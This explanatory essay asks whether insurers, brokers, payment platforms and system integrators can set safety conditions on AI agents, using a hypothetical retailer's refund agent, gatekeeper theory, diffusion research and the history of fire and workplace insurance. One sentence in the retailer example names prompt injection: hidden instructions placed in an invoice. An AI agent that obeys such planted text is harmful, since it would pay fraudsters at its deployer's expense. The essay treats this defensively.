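# Intermediaries as checkpoints for AI agents: can insurers, brokers, platforms and system integrators carry safety requirements?

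## Who decides how much an AI agent may do on its own?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal, plans how to reach it, and acts through software tools or accounts with little or no human approval of each step. A chatbot can explain a shop's returns policy, while an agent can look up the order, work out that the shop owes the customer money, and send a refund. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) distinguish agents from chatbots because agents interact directly with the outside world as well as with the user, and from traditional software because agents can adapt to instructions that leave out many details.

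Few companies put an AI agent to work entirely by themselves. The model provider trains and sells the underlying AI model, and the deployer puts the agent to work. Between them there are often intermediaries, organisations whose agreement or service the deployment needs, such as a system integrator that connects the agent to a company's data and software, a platform on which the agent acts, or an insurer that covers the losses. Each intermediary could make its agreement depend on a safety requirement, such as a test, a spending limit, a log or a human approval step. How much difference this makes depends on which intermediaries can actually refuse and what they require.

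### Autonomy as a setting

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to run without its user's involvement. For a company, this means in practice how much the agent may do before a person must approve. The paper's scale has five levels, each named after the user's remaining role. The last column of the table applies the scale to refunds in a shop.

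| Level | User's role | Division of work | A refund claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | A clerk handles the claim and asks the agent to summarise the order history |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can take over at any time | The agent drafts a reply while the clerk looks at photos of the damage |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and asks for advice and preferences | The agent works through the claim and asks how generous to be with a regular customer |
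| 4 | Approver | The agent stops only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential action | The agent prepares the refund and the clerk clicks "approve" |
| 5 | Observer | The user can read the logs and shut everything off, and nothing else | The agent pays; the clerk sees a list afterwards |

The essay's main claim is that an agent's level of autonomy is a choice. Developers can make a very capable agent ask before every action, or let a mediocre one run unattended on a narrow job. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which is roughly an agent's capacity to act. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can run all day without supervision (high autonomy, low agency) and do little damage. So an agent's access to tools and accounts can be restricted separately from its freedom to act without asking.

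Requiring an agent to ask for the user's approval is a weaker protection than it looks. Feng and colleagues worry that users of level 4 agents lose interest and approve everything. They also point out that if simple approval is the only check on a level 4 agent, its risks are similar to those of a level 5 agent.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the scale to 30 widely used agents, using public documents. Agents that operate a web browser are mostly at levels 4 and 5. On business platforms, a person builds the agent with some AI help, at level 1 or 2, but the finished agent often runs at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an event such as an incoming email. HubSpot's Breeze, one of these platforms, requires approval of actions by default, but agents with automatic triggers can run in the background without it.

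Humans still seem to be involved in most of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions that agents took through the company's Claude models. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. In a survey of large enterprises by the software company Dynatrace, cited in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), humans verify 69% of agents' decisions, and about half of agent projects are still pilots or proofs of concept.

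People give agents more autonomy as they gain experience with them. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, new users let the agent proceed without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they had mostly changed how they supervised it rather than stopped supervising it. But programmers can test code before they release it. The same pattern may not suit tasks such as paying suppliers, where a payment to the wrong one gives no error message.

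### A retailer and its refunds

A hypothetical retailer has forty shops, a website and a small finance department. Its AI agent reads customers' complaints and suppliers' invoices and prepares the payments, and a clerk approves each one. The managers now want the agent to pay on its own, which would move the clerk from approver to observer. The dangers are fairly ordinary. The agent could pay a forged invoice, pay a real one twice, or misread the returns policy and refund several thousand customers overnight. A fraudster could also hide instructions to the agent in an invoice, an attack called prompt injection.

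Six parties have some say:

| Party | What it can refuse | What it can require |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider | Access to the model | Compliance with its usage rules, including human review for some uses |
| System integrator | To build or switch on the link to the payment system | A pilot, payment limits, logs, a way to reverse payments |
| Payment platform | Transactions that an agent starts | Identification of the agent, caps per payment or per day |
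| Insurer | Cover for the agent's mistakes | Evidence of safeguards, tests, a human check above some sum |
| Insurance broker | To present the retailer to insurers | Very little; it finds and negotiates cover, and can warn the retailer what insurers will ask |
| The retailer's managers | The whole project | Anything they are willing to pay for |

Strictly, only the middle four are intermediaries, since the model provider and the managers are at the two ends. If the agent traded shares, a securities broker would take the payment platform's place. This kind of broker sends customers' orders to financial markets and has nothing to do with insurance.

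The model provider's rules affect the retailer unevenly. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* includes guidelines for agentic use, and a company team monitors for violations. For high-risk uses in areas such as law, finance and employment, Anthropic requires human oversight and disclosure that AI is involved. But Anthropic's *Usage policy update* limits these requirements to outputs that reach consumers, which excludes dealings between businesses. Payments to suppliers, probably the larger sums, would therefore be exempt. Refunds reach consumers, though it is debatable whether a refund for a broken kettle counts as a "financial" use in the sense intended. OpenAI's *Customer Responsibilities in Safeguarding Financial Data* tells customers not to enter card numbers, validation codes or PINs into ChatGPT. A refund agent built on ChatGPT would have to work from order numbers and leave the card details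 with the payment platform. This constrains the agent's design but does not limit how much money it may send.

In practice, the integrator decides where the approval step sits and how easily someone can remove it. It also negotiates with the retailer over who pays for a bad refund. Mack (2026), in *Contracts Covering Risk As Insurance Retreats from AI Exposure*, argues that contracts have begun to take over functions that insurance used to perform, so this negotiation may matter more than it once did. The payment platform knows less about the agent but controls the payment step. Restricting an agent's interactions also restricts the harm it can do, which Chan and colleagues give as the general reason for acting at such a point. To restrict the agent there, the platform must first be able to tell it apart from the clerk.

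Managers can find cautious advice in *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating company agents. It recommends that most enterprises begin with agents that only retrieve information or that prepare actions for a human to approve. It reserves formal evaluation for high-risk agents that carry out actions themselves, the kind this retailer is moving toward.

### What the insurer sells

A retailer buys commercial insurance to replace the risk of a large loss with a smaller, certain cost. It pays a premium, and the insurer promises to pay for the losses that the policy describes. These may be first-party losses, which the retailer itself suffers, or liabilities, which it owes to others who sue. Before agreeing, the insurer underwrites the risk, which means assessing it and deciding whether to cover it, at what price and on what conditions. An exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of loss from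 the cover. Insurers buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, so a reinsurer that will not cover AI losses can narrow what the insurers who depend on it are willing to offer. Insurers also face moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. A retailer has less reason to check refunds if its insurer covers every mistaken one. A second problem is adverse selection, which arises because the buyers who know they are high-risk are the keenest to buy insurance. An insurer that cannot tell them from careful buyers must charge everyone more, and the careful ones leave. Both problems give insurers a reason to ask about safeguards and to leave part of each loss with the policyholder.

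Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* describes the hopeful theory that developers will build safer systems because these cost less to insure. The retailer's actual policies are more complicated. According to the law firm Honigman's *AI Insurance Gap*, the body that drafts standard American policy forms introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026 general liability policies. The exclusions apply to bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury". A payment to a forged supplier doesn't fall into any of these categories, so the retailer would look to its crime or cyber policy.

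Such a policy may well not mention AI. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that the vast majority of AI agent risk sits in "silent coverage", under existing policies that neither mention nor exclude it. Many of the co-authors work for companies that sell or broker insurance, and the lead author's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has a direct interest in policies that name AI, but this claim is unflattering to the industry. Silent coverage also limits the insurer's power over the retailer, because an insurer cannot refuse a risk that it does not know it has taken on. Its signature does not serve as a checkpoint until it asks about agents when the policy comes up for renewal.

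### Kraakman's gatekeepers

The legal theory of this position dates back to *Gatekeepers*, in which Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should impose liability on parties who are not the main authors or beneficiaries of misconduct but might be able to prevent it. The parties Kraakman called gatekeepers can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. For example, an accountant can stop a fraud by refusing to sign false accounts.

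Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out Kraakman's four conditions for compelling someone to act as a gatekeeper: (1) the misconduct is serious and practicable penalties cannot deter it; (2) gatekeepers lack sufficient private reasons to stop it; (3) gatekeepers can and will stop it reliably, regardless of wrongdoers' preferences and market alternatives; and (4) legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost. Kraakman also took into account the added difficulty for innocent people who deal with the gatekeeper. Some gatekeepers are "bouncers", who turn people away on simple grounds, and others are "chaperones", who know a client well over a long period and influence what it does. The retailer's payment platform is well suited to be a bouncer, and its integrator to be a chaperone.

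Kraakman wrote about wrongdoing, mostly financial, and the retailer is doing nothing wrong. Its agent may just be badly built. The theory carries over anyway, because withholding cooperation stops a careless deployment as well as a dishonest one. But Kraakman's conditions tell lawmakers when to impose a duty, and there is a prior question of whether an intermediary is in a position to carry a safety requirement at all. For that purpose the conditions turn into five tests:

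1. Must many deployments pass through the intermediary?
2. Can it see what the agent does?
3. Does it gain by refusing unsafe deployments?
4. Is it hard for the deployers it refuses to go elsewhere?
5. Does it know what to require?

Visibility, incentive and the lack of alternatives come almost directly from Kraakman. Reach is an addition, because a rule that binds only one integrator's clients changes little across an economy. A chokepoint is an intermediary, or a small group of them, that many deployments go through and cannot easily avoid. Knowing what to require is also mostly an addition. It was a smaller problem for the lawyers and accountants Kraakman had in mind, because their job is to know the rules.

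Model providers have wide reach but poor visibility. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied run on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. Yet Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate requests from a customer's agent into one session, and cannot tell whether the financial trades that Claude orders take place. It might see an instruction to pay the retailer's supplier but not know whether a clerk reviews the payment afterwards. The integrator, by contrast, has a close view of a few clients.

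The analogy with accountants is weaker when it comes to incentives. Gatekeepers usually do not benefit from the misconduct they could prevent, according to Laidlaw (2010) in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*. But the integrator benefits from the retailer's deployment because it bills for the work, and a payment platform benefits from each transaction because it earns a fee. Even traditional gatekeepers depend financially on the clients they monitor, as Tuch (2017) notes in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*. Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, finds the problem worse among the new firms that check compliance with AI law, because they have no reputation to lose and so have a rational incentive to give clients overly positive certificates. *Market Lessons For Gatekeepers* is more optimistic, arguing that contracts alone should often give certifiers adequate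 reason to screen accurately, though it concedes that markets may fail.

Insurers have a stronger case than most for deciding how much an AI agent may do, because they lose money when they misjudge the risk. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this argument from American car insurance, which nearly every state requires owners to carry. The article also warns that much of the risk from advanced AI falls on third parties who never agreed to it. An insurer has a financial reason to care about those people only to the extent that their injuries lead to claims against a policyholder. Insurance for AI agents, unlike car insurance, is not compulsory, and a retailer that is refused cover can try another insurer or bear the losses itself.

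What to require is perhaps the least settled question. Langenbucher points out that even AI researchers have no agreed definition of technical concepts such as fairness and explainability, whereas auditors work from established accounting principles. Some requirements for a refund agent are fairly obvious, such as a daily cap or a phone call before anyone changes a supplier's bank details. But there is no agreement on how low an agent's error rate must be before it may pay out $50,000 unsupervised.

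Dividing the checks among six parties can also leave gaps. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, an article on American securities law, traces gaps in that regime to the way several firms share the gatekeeping. Staufer and colleagues describe a similar problem with HubSpot, where the platform cannot anticipate every use of an agent and the business that deploys it cannot inspect the underlying model. The retailer's insurer could easily assume that the integrator had tested the agent, while the integrator assumed that the model provider had.

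### Delay and safety

Suppose the insurer asks about the agent, dislikes the answers and excludes the agent's mistakes from cover, so the managers postpone the launch for a year. This is plausible. In a survey cited by Trout and colleagues, some 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI over fears of errors and malfunctions. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes American insurers as "regulating by withdrawal" because they exclude AI risks instead of setting standards under which they would cover them.

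The year's delay prevents any accidents the agent would have caused in that time, and the retailer may learn from other companies' accidents. But delaying autonomy doesn't by itself make it safer. Nobody has tested the agent in the meantime, capped its payments or changed how it handles bank details. When the managers lose patience, they can switch it on uninsured, with the same faults.

Requiring a human signature for its own sake also does little to help. A clerk who must approve 600 refunds a day will soon stop reading them. Anthropic argues that rules requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety. It has an interest in saying this because it sells agents, but the rubber-stamping problem is real. The insurer would do more for safety by offering cover on terms that change the agent or its surroundings. For example, it could require a clerk to approve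 payments above $500, and require the agent to first process a thousand old invoices mixed with forgeries without paying any of the forgeries.

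## Why does new technology reach organisations through intermediaries?

The retailer's system integrator can insist on payment limits because nobody in the retailer's small finance department knows how to connect an AI agent to a payment system. A company with staff who can do this work can ignore the integrator's conditions. So the reach of any requirement on integrators depends on how many companies need their help, and for how long. Research on diffusion, the spread of a technology through a population of possible users, offers two different accounts of this need.

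### Adoption by hearing and copying

In the older account, set out in Everett Rogers's 1962 book *Diffusion of Innovations*, a technology spreads much as news does. People hear of it, watch others try it, and then adopt it themselves. The total number of adopters follows an S-curve. It rises slowly at first because there are few users to copy, then steeply, then slowly again as fewer non-users remain.

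Frank Bass turned the idea into an equation in 1969, in a paper on sales of consumer durables such as televisions. In yearly steps it looks like this:

New adopters per year = (p + q × N/M) × (M − N)

M is the number of firms that will ever adopt, and N is the number that have adopted so far. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the yearly chance that a firm adopts without influence from earlier adopters, for example because of an advertisement. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how strongly earlier adopters influence the rest. With 1,000 firms and the invented values p = 0.02 and q = 0.4, 20 firms adopt in the first year. Once half have adopted, the rate is (0.02 + 0.4 × 0.5) × 500, or 110 a year. When only 100 firms are left, it has dropped to 38.

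Bass's equation has no term for an intermediary. Rogers gives a role to "change agents", such as the agricultural adviser who talks farmers into trying a new seed, but they influence adoption only by persuasion. A farmer who hears about the seed from a neighbour can buy it without asking the adviser. If AI agents spread only this way, an intermediary could recommend safeguards but would have little power to impose them.

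### Adoption by learning

*Technology Diffusion and Organizational Learning* (Attewell, 1992) describes a different obstacle, which is that a firm may know about computers and still be unable to run one. It argues that firms put off in-house adoption of a complex technology until they have enough know-how to install and operate it. Meanwhile, new organisations such as service bureaus and consultancies appear and supply what the firms lack. For example, a service bureau would run a customer's payroll on its own computer, so the customer didn't have to hire a programmer.

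Attewell's evidence covers only business computing in the United States. Attewell uses survey data and ethnographic research to study how computing spread, which skills firms needed, how people learned them and how the organisations that helped them changed. Firms typically bought computing as a service at first and later provided it in-house, and diffusion sped up as the knowledge barriers fell. Other historical work on the same period includes Yost's *Diebold and Associates, Information Technology Consulting, and the Diffusion of Knowledge*, which examines a consultancy's part in the fairly rapid corporate take-up of computers in the late 1950s, when the machines were still very expensive and their value uncertain.

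According to Attewell, simplifying the technology also lowers knowledge barriers. An intermediary can therefore lose its influence either because its clients learn to do the work or because the product becomes so easy to use that they have little to learn.

Some firms adopt new technology without waiting for help. In *The Assimilation of Software Process Innovations*, Fichman and Kemerer (1997) examined which organisations adopt despite high knowledge barriers. They studied the take-up of object-oriented programming languages, then a new and demanding way to write software, in 608 information technology organisations. Organisations were more likely to adopt if they had a larger scale of activity over which to spread the cost of learning, more existing knowledge related to the innovation, and more diverse technical knowledge and activities. A chain with four hundred shops and its own software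 team could probably build the refund agent that a chain of forty shops has to buy.

Besides passing on knowledge, intermediaries can test, accredit and regulate. Jeremy Howells's 2006 review of innovation intermediaries lists all three among their functions, so it would not be strange to ask them to carry a safety requirement. *Intermediaries, Users and Social Learning in Technological Innovation* (Stewart and Hyysalo, 2008) describes their core roles as configuring, facilitating and brokering. The retailer's integrator would configure the agent by choosing its payment limits, facilitate its use by training the clerks, and broker by passing the retailer's complaints to the model provider. A safety requirement fits most easily into configuring, because somebody has to choose the settings anyway.

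### How quickly the influence runs out

If Attewell's model applies to AI agents, intermediaries have the most influence early on, and less as know-how spreads or agents become easier to install. The invented example below illustrates the size of this effect. A thousand firms adopt agents over six years along an S-curve. The share adopting through an intermediary falls from 80% to 30%, and every intermediary imposes the same safety requirement from the start.

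| Year | New adopters | Share using an intermediary | New adopters under the requirement | Share of all adopters so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 80% | 40 | 80% |
| 2 | 150 | 70% | 105 | 73% |
| 3 | 300 | 60% | 180 | 65% |
| 4 | 300 | 50% | 150 | 59% |
| 5 | 150 | 40% | 60 | 56% |
| 6 | 50 | 30% | 15 | 55% |

The requirement reaches 550 of the 1,000 firms, even though intermediaries handle only 30% of new adoptions by the end. If the requirement begins in year 2, it misses only 40 of those 550. If it begins in year 4 and applies only to new clients, it misses 325 and reaches 225, less than a quarter of all adopters. Intermediaries handle the largest share of adoptions in year 1, when very few firms are adopting, but the largest number in year 3.

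The 55% is optimistic because it holds only if no firm avoids the requirement by doing the work itself or finding a laxer intermediary. It also applies only when firms first adopt the technology, and in Attewell's history the clients of service bureaus later took the work in-house. If half of the 550 firms do that and drop the requirement, only 275 remain under it.

Counting firms also leaves out differences in size. If Fichman and Kemerer's findings apply to AI agents, the 450 firms that adopt directly will tend to be the larger ones. If each of them runs three times as many agents as a firm that used an intermediary, the requirement would cover only 29% of the agents. This figure may be too low, since large firms hire consultants too.

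The argument that influence is temporary applies best to integrators, because they sell mostly know-how. A payment platform's position rests on its connections to banks and shops, so even a retailer with excellent programmers cannot build its own payment network. An insurer supplies money after a loss, so its influence over a client can fade if the client becomes rich enough to bear its own losses.

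### Agents in 2026

McKinsey's annual survey gives some idea of how far agents have spread. For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June about their organisations. The table compares the answers with those from 2025. "Large" means annual revenue of at least $1 billion, and "scaling" means the organisation has gone beyond pilots in at least one business function.

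| Use of AI agents | Large, 2025 | Large, 2026 | Smaller, 2025 | Smaller, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling | 27% | 40% | 21% | 22% |
| Experimenting or piloting | 43% | 33% | 37% | 37% |
| No agents | 30% | 27% | 42% | 41% |

Large organisations have been turning experiments into working deployments, while smaller ones have made little progress. This is roughly what Fichman and Kemerer would predict. It also suggests that most future adoption will be among smaller firms, which have less in-house expertise and a greater need for intermediaries. Rapid adoption may already have begun among large firms.

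These percentages are probably too high for the economy as a whole. Nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents said that their organisations regularly use AI of some kind, but the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share of American businesses using AI at 17% to 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. A Federal Reserve (2026) comparison shows how widely such estimates can differ, with 18% of firms using AI in the Census survey but 78% in another survey that weights each firm by its number of employees.

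Weighting explains only part of that gap. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) used the Census survey, which about 117,000 businesses answered (a response rate of around 10%). They found that 18% of businesses used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment. The remaining gap of 46 percentage points must come from other differences between the surveys, such as their respondents and the wording of the question. The Census figures also cover all AI, including chatbots, so the share of American businesses that run agents must be lower.

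The Census survey does not support Attewell's model especially well. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that businesses with no plans to use AI most often say it is "not applicable" to them. The next most common reason is that they don't know what AI can do, and both reasons rank above cost and technical readiness. The obstacle for these firms is closer to the one Rogers described, because they have not yet heard of a use that seems worth the trouble. Attewell's obstacle comes later, when a firm wants an agent and finds that it cannot connect one to its accounts. Most businesses that already use AI have made no operational changes to support it, but an agent that pays suppliers would probably require more changes than a chatbot does.

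Attewell's model treats the organisation as the adopter, so it does not fit employees who take up AI tools by themselves either. They behave more like Rogers's farmers. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI in 23% of firms and that 18% of firms used it in a business function, though the question about workers covered six months and the one about firms only two weeks.

There are signs of the shift to in-house work that Attewell's model predicts. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents. Van der Veken, a McKinsey partner, says that many leaders used to assume AI was beyond their own technology teams and that moving quickly required an outside partner, but now ask what they would need to build the tools themselves. McKinsey sells outside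 help, so it has little reason to exaggerate this shift. But an organisation that decides against buying software may still need an integrator to connect an agent to its payment system, and AI companies' alliances with consulting firms suggest that the AI companies still expect demand for help.

Agents have also become simpler to build because developers can often prompt an off-the-shelf model instead of retraining one. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people working on 86 agents in production or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams. About 70% relied on prompting. Writing good instructions takes skill, but a firm can learn it without hiring a machine-learning team.

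But know-how about agents goes out of date. Pan and colleagues found that a new model can break an agent whose instructions and tests the team had fitted to the old one, so some teams keep old models running alongside the new. A firm that runs its own agents has to relearn part of the job whenever it changes the model, whereas a firm that learned to run its own payroll program in the 1960s could keep using the same program. If clients grow tired of relearning, integrators could keep their influence for longer than the service bureaus did, but it is too early to tell.

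### What an intermediary cannot fix

Some of what holds agents back is ordinary technical work that an integrator can do. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) analysed 138 conference talks by practitioners, using language models for much of the reading and people to check the results. The speakers described trouble connecting agents to existing tools, frameworks and memory systems. Several projects had failed because the agent did not meet a business need, which an experienced integrator might have noticed at the start.

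An insurer can lower a different barrier, the fear of being liable for an agent's mistakes. If the retailer's managers hesitate because one night of mistaken refunds could cost a year's profit, a policy that covers the loss may be enough to change their minds. The policy does not make mistakes less likely unless the insurer attaches conditions.

Unreliability is harder for an intermediary to deal with. Pan and colleagues found that reliability, meaning consistently correct behaviour over time, was the main challenge for teams with deployed agents. The teams coped by limiting how long agents ran unsupervised and having people check the results. In 68% of the systems, the agent ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 74% depended mainly on human evaluation. Many of the interviewed teams released agents to their own staff first, where errors would do less harm. The data come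 from April to November 2025, and partly from the researchers' own professional networks. Models have also improved a great deal since, so the exact percentages matter less than the teams' methods.

*Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026), an interview study of software engineering with 16 practitioners at 12 companies, illustrates the difference between the two problems. Agents lacked information. Company knowledge was scattered across departments, models knew little about in-house programming languages, and confidentiality rules kept some data away from the strongest models. An integrator can help with most of this. But the companies also had no scalable way to verify that an agent's output was what they wanted. Software tests catch some faults, but they cannot fully prove that a program does what its designers intended.

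Solving the information problem is not enough. The most advanced company in the study had a single cloud platform, few old systems to accommodate and several agents working together in production, but people still had to check whether the outputs made sense. Another company, in a safety-regulated industry, required two people to evaluate each code review. The sample is small and leans toward large firms already interested in AI, but software is probably a favourable case for agents because programmers can test it automatically, which they could not do with, for example, a customer's claim that a kettle arrived broken.

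An intermediary can find out how much human review a model needs, even though it can't make the model itself more reliable. *READY or Not* (2026), by researchers at the AI data and evaluation company Scale AI and two universities, proposes a method for this. Given an agent, a task and several possible rules for when a person must check the work, the method selects the rule that meets a chosen reliability target with the least human review, then tests it on cases not used in the selection. Two agents performed almost equally well on their own, but to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of cases for one and 29.6% for the other.

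If those figures carried over to the retailer's 600 refunds a day, its clerks would have to check about 235 with one agent and 178 with the other. Even then, up to 144 refunds a day could be wrong, which is too many for a shop to accept. A target of 99% would presumably require far more checking, and at some point the agent would stop saving work. Still, an insurer or integrator could use this kind of test to set a review requirement for each agent instead of one rule for all.

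Firms don't necessarily grant more autonomy over time, either. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on VentureBeat surveys of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In July, 75% said they already let agents make certain changes to live systems based on automated checks alone, or were preparing to allow it within a year. In August, the figure was 56%. Such a large change in a month would be surprising, and some of the drop may come from differences between the two groups of respondents.

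Bass's curve cannot show such a retreat, because it counts firms that have ever adopted. Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, propose a model of agent use that can:

A(t) = N₀e^(−αt) + U(1 − e^(−βt))

Here A is the level of use at time t. N₀ is the initial use from novelty, which fades at rate α. U is the level of use that the agent's usefulness will eventually support, and β is the rate at which use approaches it. If α is greater than β and αN₀ is greater than βU, use falls before it recovers. Alpay and Alpay work mainly with synthetic data, so the model shows only that a dip is compatible with wide use later.

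This leaves a role for intermediaries that Attewell's model doesn't quite cover. In a few years the retailer may well employ someone who can connect an agent to its payment system, and it will then have little need for an integrator. But it may still lack good evidence that the agent can pay suppliers unsupervised. A chain of forty shops sees too few forged invoices to collect much evidence by itself, while an insurer with several hundred such clients would see many more.

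## How did insurers bring about safety standards in other industries?

Insurers learned about fires, car crashes and deaths under anaesthetic by comparing the losses of many clients, and they could now learn about forged invoices in the same way. In some industries they also paid for laboratories, inspectors and safety ratings. Insurers deserve some of the credit for large falls in deaths and injuries, but governments, engineers and doctors were working on the same hazards at the same time, and the statistics rarely show how much each group contributed. People who sell AI insurance often tell this history, and they tend to credit the falls to insurers.

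### Factory fires and boilers

Nineteenth-century textile mills burned easily, and insurers did not always reward owners who tried to prevent fires. In 1835, premiums rose for every mill owner, whatever their record, according to Hagley's *Here's a Vault post for all the savvy shoppers out there*, a library's note on an old fire insurance map. Zachariah Allen, who owned a woollen mill in Providence, Rhode Island, asked his insurer for a discount because he had installed fire doors and an early kind of sprinkler, but the insurer refused.

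Allen and some like-minded owners then insured each other. Their company accepted only well-protected factories, and according to *Zachariah Allen (1795-1882)* it charged less than other insurers and had fewer losses. A single company of this kind could not cover the loss of a whole factory, so Allen started another in 1848 and helped to set up more around New England. Policyholders got back any premiums left at the end of the term, according to *Our history* by FM, the insurer that grew out of these companies. A member who neglected the sprinklers to save money therefore risked the other members' refunds.

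No law required owners to follow the mutuals' rules, but they had to follow them to get the cheap insurance. The group later built its own laboratories, where FM Approvals tests roofs, sprinklers and fire alarms, some of them in full-scale fires.

The mutuals chose their members, so their low losses are weaker evidence of fire prevention than they seem. Suppose 20 of 100 mills are careful and have a 1% chance of a serious fire each year, while the other 80 have a 3% chance. A mutual that admits only the careful 20 would have a third of the others' fire rate even if it prevented no fires. It prevents fires only if its members become safer, or if outsiders install fire doors to get in. Both probably happened, but the loss figures can't show how often.

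Boilers needed repeated inspection because they corrode from the inside, where the owner can't see it. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which opened in 1866, sold inspections and insurance together. Its inspectors examined each boiler before the company covered it and regularly afterwards. Binding standards came decades later, after a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905. Massachusetts then wrote its own boiler rules, and in 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a code that states and cities later adopted as law. Many states let insurers' licensed inspectors do the legally required inspections.

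Boiler explosions became rare over the following decades, though it's hard to say how much of the decline was due to insurers. Their inspectors must have caught many cracked plates, but steel and construction methods also improved, and electric motors replaced many factory steam engines.

### Electricity

Electric wiring was a new fire hazard in the 1890s, and a property insurer could not easily tell a safe lamp from a dangerous one. In 1894 insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which wrote standards for electrical and fire safety equipment, tested products and put its mark on those that passed. An insurer could then look for the mark instead of assessing every lamp in a shop itself.

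UL had no legal power to make a manufacturer submit a product. But retailers and wholesale buyers came to expect UL's mark, as Trout and colleagues point out, so uncertified appliances became hard to sell. Building rules also pushed manufacturers to get certified. Fire insurance underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and it drafts the National Electrical Code, which requires certain products to be certified by approved laboratories such as UL. The code becomes law only when a state or local government adopts it, but nearly all do. CSIS attributes this to insurers, which grade how strictly each community enforces its codes and set premiums accordingly.

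These grades are quite detailed. One American schedule scores a community's fire protection from 0 to 105.5 points, based on its emergency communications, water supply and fire department. Another collects more than 1,200 pieces of data on building codes and their enforcement. Trout and colleagues argue that the discounts exist because the schedules work, and cite a finding that up-to-date building codes bring $11 of benefits for each dollar they cost. That finding is good evidence for the codes, but it doesn't show how many towns would have adopted them without the discounts.

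Trout and colleagues illustrate UL's own effect on fires with a modern example, the arc-fault circuit interrupter, which cuts the power when it detects the kind of sparking in a wire that can start a fire. UL studied the technology in 1995 and issued a standard in late 1996, and the electrical code required the devices from 1999. Government engineers estimated that the devices could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Home fires involving electrical failure fell about 27%, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019.

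The code mostly applies to new or replaced wiring, so many homes still lacked the devices in 2019. Other kinds of home fires also became less common over the same years. By the 1990s UL no longer depended on insurers for its funding, so the example is better evidence about private testing than about insurance. Insurers can fairly take credit only for funding the laboratory at a time when nobody else had set one up.

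### Workplace injuries

An injured American worker in 1900 had to sue the employer and usually lost. Fishback's encyclopaedia article on workers' compensation lists the three defences employers could use: the worker had known of the danger, a fellow worker had caused the accident, or the worker had been partly at fault. Surveys from the time found that only about half of the families of workers killed on the job received anything, and the average payment was around half a year's wages. Aldrich writes in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* that accidents were so cheap for employers that American industry developed with little attention to safety.

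Workers' compensation laws made accidents expensive for employers by requiring them to pay fixed benefits for injuries at work, whoever was at fault. New York passed the first state law in 1910, but the courts struck down its compulsory scheme, and the state had to amend its constitution before trying again in 1913. Forty-four states passed such laws between 1911 and 1921. Employers generally had to insure against the cost with a private insurer or through a state fund.

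Insurers then had a reason to visit factories. They advise employers on refitting workplaces and training staff, according to an article by Ben-Shahar and Logue for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They also adjust each employer's premium to its own record of claims, which is called experience rating. In large firms, managers put guards on machines, hired safety engineers and set up safety committees. According to *A Short History of Private and Public Activities*, some private safety standards became law in the early 1970s, when the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration adopted the existing standards of the private American National Standards Institute as regulations.

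Some accounts credit insurers' inspectors with a 50% fall in injury rates between 1926 and 1945. The official figures that Aldrich reproduces for manufacturing do not support this:

| Year | Injuries per million hours worked | Change since 1926 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1926 | 24.2 | |
| 1931 | 18.9 | −22% |
| 1939 | 14.9 | −38% |
| 1945 | 18.6 | −23% |
| 1950 | 14.7 | −39% |
| 1960 | 12.0 | −50% |
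| 1970 | 15.2 | −37% |

By 1945, the injury rate had fallen 23% from its 1926 level. War production had pushed injuries back up, so 1939 or 1950 is a fairer year to compare, but the rate had fallen less than 40% by either year. It did not reach half its 1926 level until 1960, and it rose again afterwards. Most states had compensation laws by 1920, so a series that starts in 1926 leaves out the years when the laws first took effect.

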